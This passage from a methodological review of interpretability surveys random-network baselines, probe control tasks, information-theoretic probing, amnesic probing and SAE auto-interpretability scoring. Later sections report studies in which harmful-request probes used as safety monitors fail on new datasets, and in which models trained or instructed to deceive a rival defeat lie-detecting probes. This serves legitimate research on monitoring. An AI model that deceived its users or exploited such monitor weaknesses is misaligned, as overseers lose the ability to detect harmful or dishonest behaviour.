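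The reply is convincing as a response to the claim that the network learned to compute something. It is less relevant to a company that wants to detect negative reviews from a network's activations, because the detector works equally well wherever the information came from. Shuffled labels and new data are a better test for that company.

### Limits of the random-network test

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.0099. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, about 0.0042. No layer could meet that requirement, even if it beat all 100 random networks by a wide margin. The researcher would need at least 239 random networks. Testing each of the 73,728 features in a large SAE this way would take almost 1.5 million. Pfau and colleagues note the same problem with shuffled labels, where the number of shuffles has to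 grow in proportion to the number of layers.

Two other methods need fewer random networks. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher could count layers with a p-value of 0.0099 as significant if at least three of the 12 layers had p-values that low. The researcher could also put the layers' scores on a common scale and compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. That is a single test, so 100 random networks are enough.

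Using a large Z to get around the limit means converting it into a tiny p-value, which requires assuming that the random scores follow a bell curve far beyond the range of the 100 observed. Z is also a poor measure of effect size, because it depends on how much the random networks differ from one another. A Z of 25 means a gain in R² of 0.075 if the standard deviation among the random networks is 0.003, but only 0.025 if it is 0.001.

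The researchers would need to compare the network's later layers with its embeddings to support their conclusion from the place-name result, that the network eventually encodes more about space than its embeddings do. The random blocks lose information, so a trained network that only passed on what was in the embeddings would score 0.45 at the last layer and beat the random blocks by 0.07. With a standard deviation of 0.003, that would be a Z of about 23.

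Trained and random networks also differ in many ways. Training changes how strong and varied the activations are, which could make many properties easier to decode. A significant result is therefore not enough to tell which change was responsible.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

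- Estimation error is variation that comes from the random seed, the dataset or the settings. It also covers errors such as failing to correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly. In one of Pfau and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, a texture affected the activations differently from image to image at most layers, so no single concept vector could describe it well.
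- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The last problem is measuring something other than what is claimed, such as reporting that a network computes a property when the evidence is that a probe can decode it.

Standard statistical methods deal with estimation error, and a well-chosen null helps with mismatched claims, but neither solves the other two problems. A poor explanation can still fit a trained network much better than it fits random ones, and several rival explanations can all do the same.

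The paper gives a small example of non-identifiability. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who removes B finds that the output still equals X and concludes that the mechanism runs through A. Another researcher removes A and concludes that the mechanism runs through B. Both explanations reproduce the output perfectly, so comparing them with random networks cannot settle which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because the two are equally simple.

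A different experiment can show which explanation is right. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. The remaining explanation is that either component is enough. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance where to look for them.

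## Probe accuracy and the dispute over control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on both the network's activations and what the probe learns in training. Suppose a probe labels 97% of words correctly as nouns, verbs and so on. The activations may encode the grammar of each sentence, or they may encode little more than which words are present, with the probe learning the grammar from its labels. Researchers in natural language processing began arguing about this around 2018, using networks much smaller than today's. The same problem has since come up with probes meant to detect lies and harmful requests.

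### Untrained networks and plentiful labels

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared several ways of training LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. It included an LSTM with random weights as a baseline. Each probe used the activations for one word to classify its part of speech as one of 45 tags.

| Share of the labelled sentences used to train the probe | Each word's most common tag | Untrained LSTM, first layer | LSTM trained as a language model, first layer |
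|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

Training the network appeared to raise probe accuracy by only three percentage points when all the labels were used, but it raised accuracy by 20 points when 1% of them were used. With that 1%, the untrained network did worse than a lookup table that ignores context.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each activation in a random but consistent way, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage at tagging did not come from preserving more information about the words.

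A p-value can show that a trained network beats random ones, but the size of the gap depends on how many labels the researcher gives the probe. This affects any comparison with random networks, including the formal test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorise directly. For parts of speech, the procedure is as follows:

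1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Give each word a tag at random, drawing the 45 tags about as often as they occur in real text.
3. Relabel the text so that every occurrence of a word has its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
5. Subtract this from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

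If "ran" is randomly given the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Grammar does not predict the tag, so the probe has to memorise it. Even a probe that memorises every tag in its training data can only guess the tags of words that were not there.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer.

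| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP was far better at learning arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer removed much of that ability and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1.

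A high score on random tags shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. The control task also covers only one kind of memorisation. Its labels depend on a single word, so it cannot detect the kind Zhang and Bowman suspected, in which a probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words.

### Which layer knows more grammar?

Researchers often use probes to compare layers. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for parts of speech, but selectivity gives the opposite order:

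| Activations | Real tags, linear probe | Random tags, linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM reading ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity to help predict its part of speech, and that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better.

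But nearly all of the reversal comes from the drop in accuracy on the random tags. Between the first layer and the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones. A layer that retained less information about word identity, without representing grammar any better, would also gain selectivity. The reversal is a good reason to distrust the accuracy ranking, but it doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

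### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between what a representation encodes and what a probe learns. (A representation is the set of activations that a probe reads.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Probing is an attempt to find out how much information a representation R carries about a property T, such as a word's part of speech. The natural measure is mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the representation.
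2. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, cannot be lower than H(T | R) except through sampling error. The best-performing probe therefore gives the closest estimate, however complex it is.
3. Processing data cannot add information to it. A network computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation cannot contain more about grammar than the sentence does.
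4. If no two sentences produce the same activations, it is possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from them. The representation then contains exactly as much information as the sentence.

A perfect probe would therefore measure how much English sentences reveal about parts of speech, which is a fact about English, not about the network. The same reasoning applies to a random network whose activations are all different, which helps explain why random networks do so well.

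Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word only one tag, so the best solution to the task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is true, but Hewitt and Liang were asking whether the network or the probe had done the memorising.

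### How much context adds

Instead of selectivity, Pimentel and colleagues propose the gain, which compares a representation with a version of itself that has lost some information. If c is the function that removes the information, then

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In their experiments, R was BERT's activation for a word, and c(R) was the word's fixed vector from an older method called fastText. The gain therefore measures what context adds to the word alone. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the best.

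For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five of the 11 languages tested. For dependency labels, which mark relations such as subject and object, BERT did better in every language. The largest gain, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

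Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, but the relative size of BERT's gain depends heavily on the denominator. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained once the words were known.

Six of the 11 estimates for parts of speech were negative, though the one for Telugu rounded to zero. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations identify the word and so carry at least as much information as the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues explain that with limited training data, the probes on BERT fell further short of the ideal than those on fastText.

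They also tried a "one-hot" code, which contains only the identity of each word. In theory, this holds at least as much information as a fastText vector, since anyone who knows the word can look up its vector. Yet in English it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText. The estimates therefore reflected both how much information each representation held and how easily a probe could learn from it.

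The argument is weakest at its first step. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original but is less informative to someone without the key. Researchers who probe a network usually want to know whether it has put information into a usable form. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer such a definition. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A probe that predicts the labels well would shorten the message, but Bob doesn't have one.

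In their "online" method, Alice sends the labels for 0.1% of the data without any help. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If K is the number of tags and t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability that the current probe gives to the labels in the next block)

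A probe that learns from a few examples produces a shorter message than one that reaches the same final accuracy only after seeing most of the data, so the length measures both accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Voita and Titov's other method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe, gave similar results on the task below.

Voita and Titov applied the online method to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a large MLP with two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without a probe would take a little over 5,000 kilobits.

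| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy | Random tags, accuracy | Real tags, kilobits | Random tags, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. But the random tags needed a much longer message, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at layer 0 with ten probe settings. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, but the random tags needed the longer message in all ten.

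Message length also ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. Both measures are meant to fix the same weakness in accuracy, but they give opposite rankings on the example that made selectivity well known. Nobody knows independently which ranking is correct, so the experiment can't show which measure is better.

Message length doesn't always rank networks consistently either. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's second layer with a random network on coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The online method gave a shorter message for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but their other method gave a slightly shorter one for the random network (54.3 against 56.8).

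*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can easily game either one alone. Both approaches make probing worthwhile again after Pimentel and colleagues' argument, since a network can make information easier to extract without adding any. But the result always depends on the kind of probe. Information that a two-layer MLP can learn quickly may be hard for a linear probe or the network's later layers to extract.

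### Random labels do not isolate the probe

Selectivity relies on the assumption that the representation can't contain the random labels, so that accuracy on the control task reflects the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 small before and after randomising all its weights. They used two ordinary probes and a method that trains a string of artificial tokens to put before the input, so that GPT-2 itself answers a question about the sentence.

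| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The MLP's accuracy fell by 24 points between the two columns for random tags. In Hewitt and Liang's earlier results, the same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on random tags, depending on which activations it was given. A trained network can make words easier or harder to recognise, which affects how well a probe can memorise their labels.

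Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network (19.8), which would make it the least trustworthy. Yet on the random network, it did little better on the real tags than always choosing the most common one (12.6%), so it seems to have learned the least by itself. Neither baseline is wrong, but a researcher's conclusion could depend on which one they reported. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations. Comparing layers or networks with it is riskier, because both accuracies in the subtraction can change.

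### Information the network has no need for

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a network's representations contain the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with the task because it never varied. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

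The researchers then probed both groups for tense, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Results were similar for probes of whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The automatic method used to split the sentences by tense matched existing labels only 89% of the time, but a few misplaced sentences are unlikely to explain such close agreement.

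Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which was still above chance and about equal for the two groups.

In a cleaner test with artificial data, the task was to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks. Networks apparently keep some irrelevant information when they have enough capacity.

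### Removing the information

*Amnesic probing* goes a step further by deleting the information and observing what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's final activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.
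4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions and measure again.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
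| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it badly, far more than removing random directions did.

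When Elazar and colleagues removed information about dependency labels from BERT's activations, word-prediction accuracy fell by 87 points, but only about five of those points are specific to the labels. The activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that dependency labels matter for word prediction.

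Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the network (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the correlation would have needed to be about 0.89 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the property.

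Even that case has limits, because BERT could see the word it was predicting in these experiments. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. The network may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so that the final layer no longer depended on them.

### Harmful requests and surface cues

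Developers would like to use probes as safety monitors that need little compute, for instance to detect a harmful request from a model's activations. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the network or the probe learned to identify harm, provided the probe detects harm itself and not something that accompanied it in the probe's training data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on other datasets, with these results for three of the 14 combinations:

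| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | New harmless prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The Gemma probe missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench. Random guessing would have caught about half of them, so the probe had probably learned a distinction other than harmful versus harmless. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since the harmful training prompts were questions from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones were instructions from Alpaca. Such a probe would label a harmful instruction as harmless.

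Two further experiments support this kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased prompts as harmless.

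The researchers also trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the original datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The datasets were therefore too easy to reveal whether a probe had learned anything deeper, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary. For a safety monitor, the word-counting classifier is a more relevant control than random tags, because the worry is that a probe has learned meaningful but superficial patterns. The models may still represent harmfulness, and a probe trained on more varied prompts might find it.

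### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe can fail completely even when the information is easy to decode. In the paper's game, a language model's prompt contains a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time.

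Researchers often report such probes' AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

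In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the training labels cannot determine which one the probe has learned. The two are always opposites in conversations with rivals, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. More data from conversations with allies would not reveal the ambiguity, and the probe would get an excellent score on a held-out test of such conversations whichever of the two it had learned.

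In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B instructed to deceive rivals. One probe had been trained on conversations with allies under the same system prompt, and the other on conversations with allies under a different one. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals in place of allies, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

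The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret value, so a probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much that helped. Jayabahu also does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the failures in other studies, such as one by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC fell to 0.376 after the models were trained further. But the game shows that a score below chance is not evidence that a model has lost track of the truth.

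### How far truth probes transfer

Some probes work beyond their training data. Jayabahu cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, examined where truth probes transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and did well on the other four. The probes also transferred to some existing deception tests.

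The probes failed almost completely on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement. The second dataset separates truth from expectation, as Jayabahu's conversations with rivals do.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports poor transfer between datasets, and interprets it as evidence against a single, universal truth signal. Ying and colleagues disagree with that inference, because a probe trained on one kind of truth may miss a more general direction. When they trained a probe on all their datasets together, it did well on every one, which shows that a general direction exists for those datasets. But the training data included every kind of lie in the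 test, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind.

Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along these directions to test whether the model uses them. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. The general direction made its answers slightly worse, even though it was the better detector across datasets.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit and partly reflects selection, because they chose the best probe after seeing the results. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that choosing a probe in advance can achieve a similar improvement, but only if the type of deception is already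 known.

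## Automated scores for sparse autoencoder features

Unlike a probe, which starts from a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled, an SAE finds its features without labels, so each one needs a description afterwards. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Language models also test the descriptions, and papers report the average score as a measure of how interpretable an SAE is.

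### From activations to a score

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the feature is most active, often with some weaker examples.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the feature.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active.

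The test has three common versions. In simulation, the model estimates the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. In detection, the model judges whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the researcher marks some tokens in each passage and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

The meaning of a score depends on what share of the test passages activate the feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used set of tests for SAEs. For each feature, its detection test uses ten random passages and four that activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.839 on this test for an SAE for the Gemma-2-2B model, which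 is only 44% of the way from that 71% to a perfect score. Other researchers use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%.

### Easy negatives and missing examples

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday" and its description is "days of the week". The test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. If only one of the random passages mentions another day, the judge gets that passage wrong and the description scores 99%. If all 50 inactive passages mentioned other days, the same description would score 50%.

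Descriptions that are too broad appear to be common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels and called 101 of the features "plural nouns". Notes beside these labels recorded differences between the features, such as whether a feature was active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

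A shared label can still be correct. The 101 features come from many layers of two networks, and several of them may respond to plural nouns. Many of the other labels also concern nouns and verbs, so the overlap is probably greater than in a random sample of features. But a researcher who reads "plural nouns" can't tell which of the 101 features it refers to, even if the label has a high detection score.

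McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on similar text. The judge must use the description to tell passages that activate only the feature from passages that activate only one of the others. A description that fits both sets of passages equally well would score about 0.5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar idea. It tests each description on 50 random passages where the feature is inactive, and on up to 50 where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

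The examples that activate a feature also do not show what text it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages resembling each feature's examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

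These results also cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues started with. They dropped features that were rarely active and those that often stopped responding when their examples were shortened. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simple features.

### Good scores without the description

The way researchers construct a test can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their descriptions. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, 91% of the active examples were 17-token extracts with the strongest activation on the ninth token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was 97.9% accurate, averaged over active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

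Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program that made the tests. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions instead, the rule would score 88.0%, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. But another rule, which scored 96.9%, only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect its score.

The language models do not seem to have used the shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few examples where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. Their scores may therefore reflect real understanding of the descriptions, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

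Chen also built a simulation test from extracts cut at random points. One commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The best rule based only on a token's position reached 0.015. The 0.331 is much lower than 0.838, but it is better evidence that the descriptions contain information about the features. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

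### SAEs trained on random networks

A good description of a feature may still say little about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the logic of random-network nulls to SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model:

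| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The model before any training |
| Random weights, including embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | As above, but with the learned token vectors kept |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

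For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features, had a Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The paper's title is therefore a little too general, though the abstract limits the claim to "many settings".

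The true averages could differ even if the results overlap. If scores varied between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 features would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. But a metric meant to show that an SAE has found learned features should separate trained and random networks by much more than that.

A feature, like a probe, can track a word in a random network because the word always starts from the same vector. The noise control helps explain the result by removing that consistency. The random networks' scores therefore probably come from patterns in the text that survive random processing.

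Heap and colleagues show with a simple model how this could happen. Suppose a token's vector x is a sum of a few items from a dictionary D, with weights z and some noise:

x = Dz + noise

If x = Dz + noise, where z has only a few nonzero entries, then multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + new noise. The result is still a sum of a few dictionary items, with the same coefficients z but a new dictionary WD, which an SAE could learn. Small experiments suggested that random layers can also make their inputs look sparser than they were. The researchers do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

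### Token entropy

To find out what kinds of features the SAEs had learned, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, its token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The researchers calculated each feature's entropy from the examples used to write its description.

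In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features there depended less on single words. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not show the same increase. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained networks from the random ones, even though their interpretability scores were similar.

Entropy is more useful alongside a prediction score than by itself, because a feature that is active on many different tokens and still has an accurate description is unlikely to be a simple word detector. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is good, because entropy was also high in the noise control, whose features were almost impossible to describe. It also does not measure abstraction directly, since a feature for words beginning with "s" would have high entropy without representing a complex idea.

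### Tests on which trained networks do better

Other tests give clearer differences. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the final version of Pythia-1B and on its initial weights. The trained network had only slightly higher interpretability scores, but it was well ahead on two tests that use known concepts:

- Sparse probing finds the one feature, or the few features, whose activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession, and trains a classifier on them.
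- Spurious-correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. The researcher removes features linked to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions in balanced data.

The random network scored better on a related test, targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing networks on either removal test is misleading, because both tests measure changes relative to classifiers that start out less accurate on a random network.

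Chanin later checked the tests on artificial data whose true features were known. When ten features were removed, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious-correlation removal than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. When 500 were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true feature recovery. Chanin recommends against using either test.

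Sparse probing did much better in this audit, so it is the stronger evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks. But part of the advantage comes from the networks themselves, since a classifier that could use all the activations was 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the random one.

Heap and colleagues describe two earlier studies that also found differences in favour of trained networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores separated trained one-layer language models from random ones, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. The other study found that SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better in networks trained on chess games than in random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is a harder test for a random network because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to rare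 items in the input as many words do.

These findings are compatible with the similar interpretability scores. An automated score can be high for any pattern a language model can describe, however simple, while the chess and probing tests check for particular concepts.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE and left the trained network unchanged. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction each feature contributes to the reconstruction. The table gives results for BatchTopK, one type of SAE, on Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

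| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction stays close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | The directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The patterns that activate each feature | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports scores for the baselines and trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). The baseline scores come from different baselines. Among them, the frozen decoder did best on sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder did best on causal editing, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures.

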